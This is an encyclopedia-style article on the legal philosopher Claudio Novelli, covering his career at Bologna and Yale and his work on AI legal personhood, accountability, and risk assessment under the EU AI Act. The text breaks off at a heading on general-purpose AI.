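# Claudio Novelli: career and work on AI law

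## Training and posts at Bologna, Luxembourg and Yale, and the people he writes with

Claudio Novelli is an Italian legal philosopher who works on AI law. He studied law and took his doctorate at the University of Bologna, stayed as a postdoctoral researcher, and later joined Yale University's Digital Ethics Center. He is best known for his writing on whether an AI system could be a legal person, able to hold rights and duties as humans and companies do, and on how to assess risk under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. More recently he has written on who should enforce the Act. He publishes mostly with co-authors, though he wrote his book *The Concept of Legal Personhood* (2026) alone.

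### Law degree and doctorate

Novelli graduated in law from Bologna in 2017 with the highest mark and honours. According to his staff profile at the University of Bologna, his thesis was titled "Presumptions and Fiscal Reason". A presumption is a legal rule that lets a court or tax office treat one fact as true once someone has proved another. In tax law, for instance, an unexplained bank deposit may count as income unless the taxpayer shows otherwise. The subject lies between legal theory and tax law. Giorgio Bongiovanni, a full professor of philosophy of law at Bologna, supervised the main thesis, and Andrea Carinci supervised the part on tax.

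He then trained for legal practice. His undated *Curriculum Vitae*, which has entries up to 2024, lists a period as a trainee lawyer in 2017 and an internship at the Court of Appeal of Bologna from 2017 to 2019. His first two articles, both from 2019, deal with Italian case law on when a hosting provider, such as a social network, is liable for what its users post. He had already begun to work on AI by 2018, when he gave a paper on legal fictions in AI regulation at a workshop in Salzburg. A legal fiction is a statement that the law treats as true although everyone knows it is false, and some theorists regard the personhood of companies as one.

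Novelli started his doctorate, which overlapped with the internship, in 2018 on a Bologna scholarship. He was in the Law, Science and Technology programme and did the doctorate as a *cotutelle* with the University of Luxembourg, an arrangement in which two universities supervise one thesis. Giovanni Sartor supervised it at Bologna and Johan van der Walt at Luxembourg, where the degree was in law. Novelli defended the thesis, *AI and legal personhood*, on 16 June 2022. It weighs the case for and against giving AI systems legal personhood, mainly in civil law.

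He had published parts of this research before the defence. An article with Bongiovanni and Sartor on the concept of legal personality came out in *Jurisprudence* in 2021, and one he wrote alone came out in *AI & Society* shortly afterwards. He had also presented the topic at a Helsinki workshop on legal personhood in 2020 and at North Carolina State University in 2021.

### Postdoctoral work and teaching at Bologna

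Novelli held his postdoctoral post at the Centre for Digital Ethics, part of Bologna's Department of Legal Studies. He lists two projects from this period, both with the philosopher Luciano Floridi as principal investigator.

The Fujitsu project, on the nature of accountability in AI, ran throughout 2022, so it began some months before he defended his thesis. Accountability here concerns who must answer to whom for what an AI system does. Novelli gave a paper on that question in Valencia in 2022 and published it with Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo the following year. In the paper, his emphasis shifted from whether the AI system itself could be liable, which was the question in his thesis, to the people and organisations around it.

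The second project, on the ethics of AI, auditing methods and "insurtech" (digital technology in insurance), ran from 1 February 2023 to 1 February 2025. Auditors and insurers both need a way to assess how risky a particular AI system is, and Novelli's papers on risk under the AI Act date from the same period. In 2023, he presented a proposal for evaluating AI risks at the Society of Legal Scholars' annual conference at Oxford Brookes University.

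His teaching has been closer to general jurisprudence. He became a tutor in philosophy of law at Bologna in November 2017 and a teaching assistant in the same subject in 2018, working with Bongiovanni. He also assisted on courses in the theory of law and justice and, in the political science faculty, on multiculturalism and cultural relativism. In 2023–2024 he taught his own 24-hour course on logic and legal argumentation as an adjunct professor. Since 2019 he has been on the editorial board of *Athena*, a Bologna journal of law and philosophy.

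### The move to Yale

Floridi founded the Yale Digital Ethics Center in 2023. Its stated aim is to increase the benefits of digital innovation while reducing its risks, according to *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher* in the student newspaper, the Yale Daily News. The center does policy work as well as research, and in 2025 it held a summit for US state lawmakers, who had no federal AI law to follow and had seen more than 700 AI bills introduced in 2024.

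Novelli's link with the center began as a secondary one. In the *Curriculum Vitae* he describes himself as a postdoctoral research fellow at Bologna and an "International Fellow" at Yale, and his page at the University of Bologna has the same two titles. At some point the Yale post became his main one. No announcement fixes the day, but the affiliations on his papers narrow it down:

- In Novelli, Floridi and Sartor's *AI as Legal Persons*, a preprint that Novelli announced on 25 November 2024, he puts Bologna first and Yale second.
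- On 30 April 2025 Novelli shared a notice of another paper, on the future of AI regulation under the Trump administration. It lists him under Yale only, and Floridi under both Yale and Bologna. A notice of 3 May 2025 again has him at Yale alone.

The contrast with Floridi in the April notice is fairly good evidence that Novelli had given up his Bologna affiliation rather than left it out for brevity. He therefore most likely moved between late November 2024 and the end of April 2025. The insurance project at Bologna was due to end on 1 February 2025, which would fit, although nothing directly connects it to the move. His social media profile also describes him as a postdoc at Yale, but the description is undated.

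In March 2025, Floridi (2025), in *Jobs at Yale*, advertised full-time postdoctoral posts at the center for researchers from a range of disciplines to study the human, social and environmental effects of digital technology. The author note to *The Concept of Legal Personhood*, which Hart Publishing published on 19 February 2026, lists Novelli as a postdoctoral researcher at the Digital Ethics Center. This is the latest dated statement of his position, and his post at the end of 2026 remains unconfirmed.

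### Co-authors

Floridi is Novelli's most frequent co-author and the only one who appears in every main strand of his work. He is a philosopher who writes on information and digital ethics. *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, a paper on the international governance of AI, lists his affiliations at both Yale and Bologna. He and Novelli have written together on accountability, risk, generative AI, legal personhood and digital democracy. Floridi also led both projects Novelli worked on at Bologna and directs the center Novelli joined, so much of Novelli's output since 2022 has come from research groups under Floridi's direction.

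Sartor is an older connection. He works on legal informatics, the study of how computing and law bear on each other, and on the logic of legal reasoning. In a paper with Novelli and colleagues, he gives his affiliations as the European University Institute in Fiesole and the University of Bologna. He and Novelli have worked on legal personhood, from the 2021 article to the 2024 preprint. They also co-wrote a textbook chapter on interpretation in law, published in 2022.

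Novelli wrote the papers on risk under the AI Act with Floridi, Taddeo, Federico Casolari and Antonino Rotolo. Taddeo, a philosopher then at the Oxford Internet Institute, works on digital ethics, including its application to cybersecurity and defence. Casolari specialises in EU law, and Rotolo is a legal philosopher with a strong interest in formal logic. Both were at Bologna when the papers appeared.

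All three also worked with Novelli on other projects. Taddeo co-wrote the accountability paper and another on "machine unlearning", which means removing particular data from a model that has already learned from it. She and Casolari contributed to a 2023 article on the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law on compensation for harm caused by AI. Rotolo's other paper with Novelli is more technical. With the computer scientist Guido Governatori, they looked at how to automatically check whether business processes comply with the AI Act. This requires translating legal duties into a form that a program can process, and is probably the part of Novelli's research closest to his teaching of logic.

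Novelli wrote a study of generative AI in EU law with Floridi, Casolari, the intellectual property lawyer Giorgio Spedicato and Philipp Hacker, a German scholar of law and technology who was then at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). The study covers liability, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

Novelli's co-authors have changed somewhat since he moved to Yale. He wrote the paper on US regulation with Akriti Gaur, who is also at Yale. He wrote another with Jessica Morley and Floridi on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where firms can test AI systems before marketing them. He and Federico Galli examined what the AI Act means by "vulnerability".

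### The AI Act as of December 2026

Most of this work takes the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as its subject or its background. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. It places duties mainly on *providers*, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on *deployers*, who use them professionally. How heavy those duties are depends on the level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels:

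- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits nine practices outright. Among them are social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet.
- **High risk.** These systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can fall into this class because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is on a list in Annex III of the Act. The list includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can have a loan.
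- **Limited risk.** The duties here are about openness. As the tutorial *AI Act Compliance Within the MyHealth@EU Framework* explains, people must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and AI-generated images and video must carry a label.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Most AI systems belong here, and the Act adds no specific requirements for them.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter. They do not fit the four levels well, because the same model can help with a recipe or screen job applicants. The Council and the European Parliament added the chapter while negotiating the law, and it sorts models by capability instead of by use. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its "systemic" risks. These duties have applied since 2 August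 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the timetable. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the "Digital Omnibus on AI"), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Most of the high-risk duties had been due to start six days later. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

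| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance bodies, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
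| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

In early December 2026, all nine prohibitions apply, as do the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models. The ninth prohibition, which has applied for only a few days, covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They matter most for Novelli's work on risk assessment because they include the duty to run a risk management system.

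The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires. The European standards bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The EU also mentions in the recitals to the amending law that member states had been slow to set up national authorities, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason.

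The postponement also affects systems already in use. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The later start date therefore gives providers more time to bring systems to market under the old terms.

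## Whether AI systems could be legal persons, and who answers for the harm they do

In his doctoral thesis, Novelli cautiously argued that lawmakers should treat some AI systems as legal persons. He argued that a limited legal status could spread the cost of unpredictable accidents more efficiently while protecting victims and keeping companies' incentive to innovate. Legal philosophers call this kind of argument functionalist because it justifies a status by its practical effects. It does not require AI systems to be conscious or have moral worth.

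Novelli's thesis has one part on regulation and one on the philosophy of legal personality, and each part has a matching journal article. *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context* (Novelli, 2023) gives the regulatory argument. The article first appeared online in January 2022.

### The gap in liability rules

The argument concerns a narrow group of accidents, in which a system had no defect when it was sold and its user handled it properly, but it caused harm because of something it had learned. Novelli points to AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a professional level. Its programmers knew how the network worked and what data it had learned from, yet they often could not predict its next move.

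Under negligence rules, a victim must show that someone fell below the expected standard of care. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, nobody was careless and the victim gets nothing. Strict liability avoids this by making a named party pay regardless of fault. Novelli thinks it suits high-risk systems that are not in wide use. He argues that applying it to all AI would discourage whoever had to pay, whether manufacturers or buyers. Victims would still have to prove what caused the harm, which is hard when the source is faulty data from a distant supplier.

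His own example is a software agent that trades in used cars. Suppose a dealer buys one and lets it advertise, negotiate and close sales. The agent learns that advertising bargains the dealer cannot supply attracts customers, who often then buy something more expensive. This is bait advertising, an unfair commercial practice, and nobody told the agent to do it. The table uses illustrative sums, with the buyers losing €30,000 in total and the agent having a fund of €50,000 under Novelli's scheme.

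| | Negligence | Strict liability | Limited personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the buyers sue | Dealer or developer | The party named in the rule | The agent |
| What they must prove | Carelessness and causation | Causation | That the agent's own conduct caused the loss |
| Who pays the €30,000 | Nobody, if everyone took due care | The named party alone | The agent's fund |
| If the loss is €80,000 | Nobody, if everyone took due care | The named party pays it all | The fund pays €50,000, and insurance must cover the rest |

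The status changes whom the buyers sue, and it limits what the dealer and the developer can lose to the money they have put into the fund. It changes less about what has to be proved. Novelli writes that victims would no longer have to prove negligence or trace the cause through a chain of suppliers, but he keeps ordinary liability for human mistakes. Someone must therefore still show that the failure came entirely from the machine, which he admits may be difficult.

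Current law may also handle this case better than it appears to in the table. EU consumer law already bans traders from bait advertising and gives consumers remedies against them, so a court could hold the dealer responsible whatever the software had learned.

### What the status would include, and the objections to it

Novelli proposes what lawyers call *dependent* personhood. A company has this status: it can own property and be sued, but it acts through people. An AI system with the status would have:

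- its own assets, which the people who develop, supply and use it would pay into, and which it could add to from its earnings
- an entry in a public register stating how much money stands behind it
- a certificate describing its technical features, such as its error rate and degree of autonomy, which insurers could use to set premiums
- a digital signature, so that others can tell it apart from copies of the same software.

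He would limit the status to systems that are both unpredictable and capable of serious social harm. He links these systems to the high-risk class in the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. If a programming error or misuse caused the harm, the people responsible would remain liable.

Some critics object that AI systems lack the understanding a legal person needs. Novelli replies that this matters only for independent personhood, the status of a sane adult, which he considers premature for AI. He argues that for limited purposes it is enough that a system can treat a legal rule as a reason for acting, for example by weighing a penalty.

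A more practical worry is that personhood would shield manufacturers from liability. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson raised it in 2017 with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, and Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, still opposes personhood. Novelli answers that courts can already "pierce the corporate veil", which means making the people behind a company pay its debts, and could do the same here. The register would help, and the system's design could block any deal its fund did not cover. This answer is reasonable for contracts but weaker for accidents, because nobody can know in advance how large the fund has to be.

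Novelli concedes more on safety. Manufacturers have less reason to prevent accidents if many parties share the cost, an objection he calls "fairly well-founded". He responds by drawing a comparison with cars, where buyers want safe models and the law requires certified safety devices.

The most serious difficulty is that compulsory insurance might achieve much the same result without creating a new kind of legal person. Novelli accepts this at the end of the article, saying that insurance might be preferable if letting AI systems act independently proves unnecessary or dangerous. Personhood would also let the system trade with its fund and could thereby increase it. He also accepts that ordinary strict liability might be enough if such accidents turn out to be rare.

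### Personhood as a link between facts and legal effects

The philosophical half of the thesis matches *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, 2022), published online in December 2021. The article begins with the view that "person" is a node linking the facts that give an entity that status, such as being human, to the legal effects of having it, such as the power to sue. For example, the rule that anyone who wrongfully harms another must compensate them implicitly requires both to be persons.

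On this view, known as inferentialism, a legal concept means no more than the inferences it allows. The three authors accept it as a description of how existing law uses the term "legal person", but find it incomplete. It does not explain why the term covers both humans and companies, and it gives no reason for or against extending it to anything new. It also makes the concept look fixed, although lawmakers and courts keep adjusting it as society changes.

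They turn to the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick to fill the gap. He held that three kinds of rule govern a legal institution, covering how an instance of it begins, what follows from it, and how it ends. For the trading agent, registration could create the legal person, which would then be able to own money and be sued, and removal from the register could end its personhood. MacCormick added that to understand an institution, one must know its purpose as well as its rules.

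The authors develop this point by describing a "meta-institutional" layer of values and shared beliefs that underlie the rules. They illustrate it with an imaginary society, borrowed from the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer, whose members play chess by the usual rules but as a religious ritual. These people have no concept of winning, because that concept comes from the wider practice of competitive games, not from the rules of chess. In the same way, ideas such as agency, sentience and economic usefulness underlie the rules on legal persons. Different ideas can justify different statuses, so a company and a child need not be persons for the same reason.

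Between the two layers they place "legal subjectivity", which means having, or being able to acquire, at least one right or duty. Italian courts have reasoned this way about unborn children, who are not persons under the Civil Code but can be owed damages for injury. Lawmakers could likewise limit an owner's liability to the money committed to an AI system without first agreeing that the system is a person. The authors suggest that if lawmakers did this for both accidents and contracts, the move to full personality might already be under way.

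The authors present all this as help with a coordination problem, since AI systems, areas of law and national legal systems all vary. The framework shows lawmakers which reasons to consider, but not how much weight to give each. The authors say no single property is enough for legal personhood, and they do not try to decide which systems deserve it. The case for granting it therefore still rests on Novelli's functional argument.

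The legal scholar Diana Mocanu, who favours legal personhood in degrees, has endorsed the framework "with some clarifications", according to *Legal Personhood for Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### Why the debate rises and falls

In *AI as Legal Persons*, the 2024 preprint, Novelli and colleagues step back from arguing for a status and ask why the debate has taken the course it has. They begin with two theories:

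- On the **singularist** view, an entity is a legal person if it holds, or can hold, even one right or duty. Rivers and animals that the law protects would then qualify.
- On the **cluster** view, a person holds a large bundle of legal roles, such as owning property, making contracts and being liable for wrongs. The usual bundle is that of an adult human, and other persons have a reduced version.

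A writer's theory of legal personhood affects what they ask about AI. A singularist might ask whether a system that could suffer should have the protection animals have, while someone who takes the cluster view would ask whether it should have most of the roles of a company. The Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki, a leading advocate of the cluster view, treats AI systems in *Legal Personhood* as an emerging category alongside animals and nature.

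Novelli and colleagues argue that optimism about technology pushes the debate towards the cluster view and broad sets of rights, while doubt shrinks it to single, narrow rights. They support this with a literature review based on Google Scholar searches. The 2000s fit the argument well, since machine learning was spreading and more scholars favoured personhood. The period after 2017 fits less well, because they report growing pessimism about broad personhood even though AI improved quickly. They attribute this pessimism largely to criticism of actual proposals, above all the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion of "electronic personhood" for advanced robots.

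Existing law is also an obstacle to AI personhood. The authors describe the AI Act, the reformed Product Liability Directive and the proposed AI Liability Directive as resting on the principle that AI is a product. If AI is a product, its makers and users answer for the harm it causes, and insurers can price that risk. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had already rejected personhood and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. This is the main argument that current law is enough, and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman adds that the gaps in accountability are overstated.

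Novelli and his co-authors do not expect courts to act alone. They cite Nadia Banteka's study of US cases on artificial entities, in which the most common condition for personhood was a basis in statute, at 45%. The ability to sue and be sued came next at 15%, although this test is circular because that ability results from being a legal person.

Their forecasts cover two periods:

- **The next 5 to 20 years.** Generative models spread into more devices and specialise. AI agents increasingly act as stand-ins for their users, which raises questions of representation and guardianship. The authors do not think the law will need to deal with human-level AI in this period.
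- **More than 20 years ahead.** AI may join with the human brain through implanted interfaces. The device would then become part of its user's legal identity and would need no status of its own, and nobody else could own it.

The nearer-term forecast already looks too cautious. It is based partly on the claim that sudden improvements in AI soon level off, but agents have advanced much faster since 2024 than we would expect if that were true.

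Novelli, Floridi and Sartor later turned the preprint into an article in the *Journal of Law and Society*. It describes long stable periods broken by rapid shifts when several factors coincide. The main factors are the competing theories, the capability and commercial reach of AI, and, new to the article, how far AI takes part in "socio-digital institutions". Related laws and court precedents affect how deep and lasting a shift is. The article's forecasts are conditional on these factors and now have short-, mid- and long-term stages.

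The authorship also differs between versions. The 2024 preprint has three authors. The University of Bologna's repository lists a fourth, the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner, for a chapter version with Oxford University Press, which also covers socio-digital institutions. An online index of the journal article lists only the original three, but the affiliations include Teubner's university, Goethe University Frankfurt, so he is probably a co-author of the article too.

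### State laws that rule out AI personhood

Some US states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Alexander and Caviola (2026) count such bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee has since followed. Idaho's, the first, was mostly about animals and the environment. Bills introduced since 2025 in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin deal directly with AI, declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property, marrying or bearing responsibility for harm.

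AI systems already had no rights in these states, so the main effect is to stop judges from recognising them as persons. Novelli's fund would require a change in the law there.

Alexander and Caviola oppose the bans, although they do not think today's language models should be legal persons. They argue that an AI agent with its own goals and assets might respond to legal penalties, and that the bans rule out such penalties before anyone has tested them. They also take the risks seriously, including weaker human accountability and AI systems that use property rights to build up wealth and power.

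The laws leave open whether software may run a company. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor considered this option in 2021, but thought that setting up a company for every system could be costly and inefficient.

### *The Concept of Legal Personhood* and whether his view has changed

In his 2026 book, Novelli moves from the purposes of legal personhood to the psychology behind it. Drawing on cognitive science, he argues that legal personhood grows out of how people experience the world through their bodies and culture, rather than resting on fixed properties or logical entailment. His "radial conception" starts with a central case, often the adult citizen of sound mind. Lawmakers and judges then extend the category using metaphor and similar mental tools instead of strict rules. One such metaphor describes a company as a "body" with "members".

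The book partly continues earlier work. The cluster view in the preprint already treated the adult human as the standard case, and the 2021 article had already found logical links insufficient. His view of AI has changed more. In the 2022 article, he was willing to describe AI systems as intentional agents to explain and predict what they do. In *The Artificial in “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), Novelli, Floridi and colleagues warn that the word "intelligence" encourages people to personify these systems and make mistaken assumptions about their agency, and they describe AI output as a simulation of linguistic competence.

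He also seems less sure which systems would be candidates for personhood. In 2022 he had high-risk systems in mind. In the 2024 preprint, he and his co-authors suggest that limited legal autonomy may suit low-risk systems, such as virtual assistants, and that riskier ones may need less autonomy. All of this is consistent with the functional argument, which treats personhood as a legal tool and does not require AI to have a mind. But since the doctorate he has mostly explained how people come to regard something as a person, and has argued less for giving AI legal personhood.

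### Making people answerable instead

Novelli had meanwhile worked on a different approach, which leaves responsibility with people and organisations. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, define accountability as answerability, meaning that one party must explain and justify its conduct to another. The party that answers must recognise the other's authority, be open to its questions, and have limits on its own power.

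They then break an accountability relationship into seven features, which could apply to the car dealer as follows:

- **Context:** the setting, here online sales to consumers.
- **Range:** the conduct to account for, such as the adverts and prices.
- **Agent:** whoever must answer, perhaps the dealer or the developer.
- **Forum:** whoever they answer to, perhaps a consumer authority.
- **Standards:** the rules for judging the conduct, such as the ban on bait advertising.
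- **Process:** how the questioning works, for instance an audit of the software's records.
- **Implications:** what follows from the verdict, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the software.

Policymakers can use such a relationship to pursue compliance, reporting, oversight and enforcement. Which of these goals they stress depends partly on whether they want to prevent harm or respond to it.

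Unlike personhood, this approach never lets the software take the place of the people behind it. However, an explanation does not compensate the buyers.

In 2023, Novelli and his co-authors examined the proposed AI Liability Directive, which dealt with compensation. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to win. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault led to the harmful output. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, so the directive would not have helped in the accidents that concerned Novelli in his thesis, where everyone took due care.

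The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after what the publisher's description of *Legal Personhood and Artificial Intelligence* calls sustained resistance from industry. That leaves national liability rules and the reformed Product Liability Directive, under which makers are strictly liable for defective products, including software. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses like those of the car buyers.

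## A method for assessing AI risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act aims to prevent harm by placing heavier duties on riskier systems, so the duties on a given system depend on how people judge its risk. In two papers with Casolari, Rotolo, Taddeo and Floridi, Novelli argued that the Act assesses risk too crudely. A short 2023 paper outlined an alternative, and *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) developed it in full.

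### The complaint about fixed categories

Because recruitment is on the Annex III list, software that ranks job applicants starts out as high-risk, regardless of its record or whether a recruiter checks every result. Novelli and his co-authors argue that such categories can overstate or understate the risk of a particular system. Overstating it makes companies pay for unnecessary safeguards and may keep useful products off the market, while understating it leaves people without protection.

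They also object to how the Act handles conflicts between rights and other interests. Facial recognition might make a public square safer while reducing the privacy of everyone who crosses it. In their view, the Act settles such conflicts in advance for a whole field and treats rights like technical standards that a product either meets or fails. They would keep the four risk levels but apply them to concrete scenarios, so the same system could be high-risk in one setting and limited-risk in another.

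### Four determinants of risk

The authors borrow their model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. Its reports explain risk through hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and the climate researcher Nicholas Simpson and colleagues added response in 2021. Novelli and colleagues apply all four to software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

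- **Hazard** is the source of possible harm, such as outdated training data or a model whose workings nobody can inspect.
- **Exposure** is what the hazard could damage. Here that means the defendants, along with principles such as equality and the right to a defence.
- **Vulnerability** is whatever makes the harm more likely to affect someone badly, such as poverty, or a judge who does not understand the software's limits.
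- **Response** covers the safeguards already in place. One example is a rule against using postcodes, which can reveal a defendant's ethnic or social background.

Each determinant of risk is made up of concrete factors, called drivers, which can interact in three ways. Drivers *aggregate* when they arise separately but both add to the risk, like a coding mistake and poor supervision. They *compound* when they produce a particular effect together. Biased data is worse in an opaque model, for example, because the bias is harder to find and correct. They *cascade* when one sets off another, as when opacity makes a system unpredictable and therefore hard to manage. Novelli and his co-authors criticise the Act for ignoring these interactions, although it takes some account of the determinants.

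The method also covers risks from outside the AI system, such as unclear liability rules, and risks that regulation creates. Before banning a tool, for example, lawmakers should consider the benefits people would lose and the dangers of whatever would replace it.

### From drivers to a risk level

The next step is to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Likelihood depends on the hazards and on how well the response counters them. Severity depends on the hazards, on what they could damage and on how vulnerable the people affected are. A matrix then gives the risk level:

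| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

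The authors accept that others might fill in some cells differently. Some choices are surprising, such as counting a serious harm with a 19% chance of happening as minimal risk. The paper also gives no rule for turning a set of drivers into a row and a column, so two assessors could agree on every driver and still reach different risk levels.

### The proportionality test

The risk level from the matrix is provisional. The assessor must then check whether the restrictions attached to it are justified, given their cost. Novelli and his co-authors start from a British safety principle, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain. They draw on the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy to make that phrase measurable.

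Alexy's test has three parts. A measure must promote the aim behind it (suitability), and no equally effective measure may do less harm to the competing principle (necessity). Finally, the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The authors express this last part with a simplified version of Alexy's weight formula:

W(x,y) = (I(x) · W(x)) / (C(y) · W(y))

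Here *x* is a principle that the AI system serves, such as public safety, and *y* is a competing principle that it puts at risk, such as privacy.

- **I(x)** is how far the restrictions interfere with *x*. It is 16 for unacceptable risk, which means a ban, 4 for high risk, 2 for limited risk and 1 for minimal risk.
- **C(y)** is how important it is to satisfy *y* in this scenario: 16 for major, 4 for severe, 2 for moderate and 1 for light.
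- **W(x)** and **W(y)** are the abstract weights of the two principles, meaning their general importance apart from the case. They use the same scale.
- **W(x,y)** is the result, the concrete weight of *x* against *y*.

The authors suggest that a risk level is proportionate if the result is between 1 and 4. Since stricter rules raise I(x), a result above 4 suggests the level is too strict, and a result below 1 suggests it is too lenient.

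This range leans towards restriction. In the paper, a result above 1 means that *x* outweighs *y*, yet a ban can pass with a result of 4. That fits the British principle, which tolerates costs above the benefits as long as they are not grossly disproportionate. The paper calls the range reasonable but does not explain how it arrived at the figure of 4.

### Testing the reoffending example

For the reoffending software, the authors assume that the matrix gives "unacceptable", so they test whether a ban is proportionate. The software serves safety and threatens the principle of criminal culpability, each of which has an abstract weight of 4. Satisfying the culpability principle has a concrete importance of 4. The result for a ban is (16 · 4) / (4 · 4) = 4, which just passes.

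They do not calculate the other levels. The table does so, and also shows what happens if C(y) falls to 2.

| Risk level | I(x) | Result if C(y) = 4 | Result if C(y) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (ban) | 16 | 4, passes | 8, fails |
| High | 4 | 1, passes | 2, passes |
| Limited | 2 | 0.5, fails | 1, passes |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.25, fails | 0.5, fails |

On the paper's own scores, the ban and the high-risk rules both pass, so the test rules out the two lightest levels but gives no reason to prefer a ban to regulation. With the lower C(y), the ban fails, as the authors suggest it might, but again two levels remain.

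One reason is that C(y) stays the same whichever level the assessor tests. The formula includes the loss of public safety at each level, but not how well each level protects defendants. Alexy's necessity test could help, since it would favour the high-risk rules if they protected defendants as well as a ban would. The authors describe that test but do not apply it to the example.

The paper also contains numerical slips. It describes the 16 in this example as the interference of the "high-risk" category, but its scale gives 16 to unacceptable risk. Two earlier examples set C(y) at 8, which is not on the scale. In one of them, (16 · 4) / (8 · 2) gives 4 and passes. Changing the 8 to 4 would give a result of 8, which fails, while changing it to 16 would give 2, which passes.

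The authors say that they use numbers for clarity and that an assessor could compare the principles without them. This is a fair defence of balancing in general, but it does not justify the range of 1 to 4, which has no meaning without numbers.

The final Act also treats such software less strictly than the draft the paper used. It bans crime predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Annexa, an online guide to the Act, lists recidivism prediction among the high-risk uses in law enforcement. Lawmakers chose the high-risk category for most of these tools, an option the paper did not score.

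### Three uses, checked against the final law

Novelli and colleagues propose three uses for the method. They worked from drafts of the Act, and for two of these uses the final law places the duty on a different party.

| Use | Who would apply the method in the paper | Position in the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Setting risk levels by scenario | The Commission and national authorities | Levels still start from listed practices, products and uses |
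| Showing that a listed system poses no significant risk | Deployers | Providers, under Article 6 |
| Running a risk management system | Deployers | Providers, under Article 9 |

The authors consider the first use the least feasible. The Commission would set the main drivers for each field and the abstract weights of the principles, and national authorities would then assess individual cases. This would change how the Act works, because its risk levels come from EU product safety law, where regulators need categories they can apply and monitor easily.

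The second use has a closer match in Article 6(3), which exempts an Annex III system if it poses no significant risk of harm. A low score would not be enough, because the system must also meet one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. The provider must also document its assessment and register the system. A system that profiles people cannot qualify, so a provider of software that predicts reoffending could not use this exemption, whatever the software's score. Novelli and his co-authors also wanted to let companies challenge bans in this way, which the final Act does not allow.

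The method could still influence the conditions. The Commission can change or add conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*. Scenario assessments could be part of that evidence.

The method best fits Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The Act gives no procedure for working out how large a risk is. Even without the weight formula, the list of determinants would help a provider identify the relevant risk factors.

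Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), a chapter Novelli co-wrote, lists these deployers as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and all deployers of certain kinds of system. The chapter also mentions a six-week consultation and a mitigation plan, which were in Parliament's draft but not in the final article. The assessment must cover the groups affected, the specific risks to them, human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. These topics overlap heavily with exposure, vulnerability and response, although the 2024 paper mentions this assessment only briefly.

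### General-purpose AI

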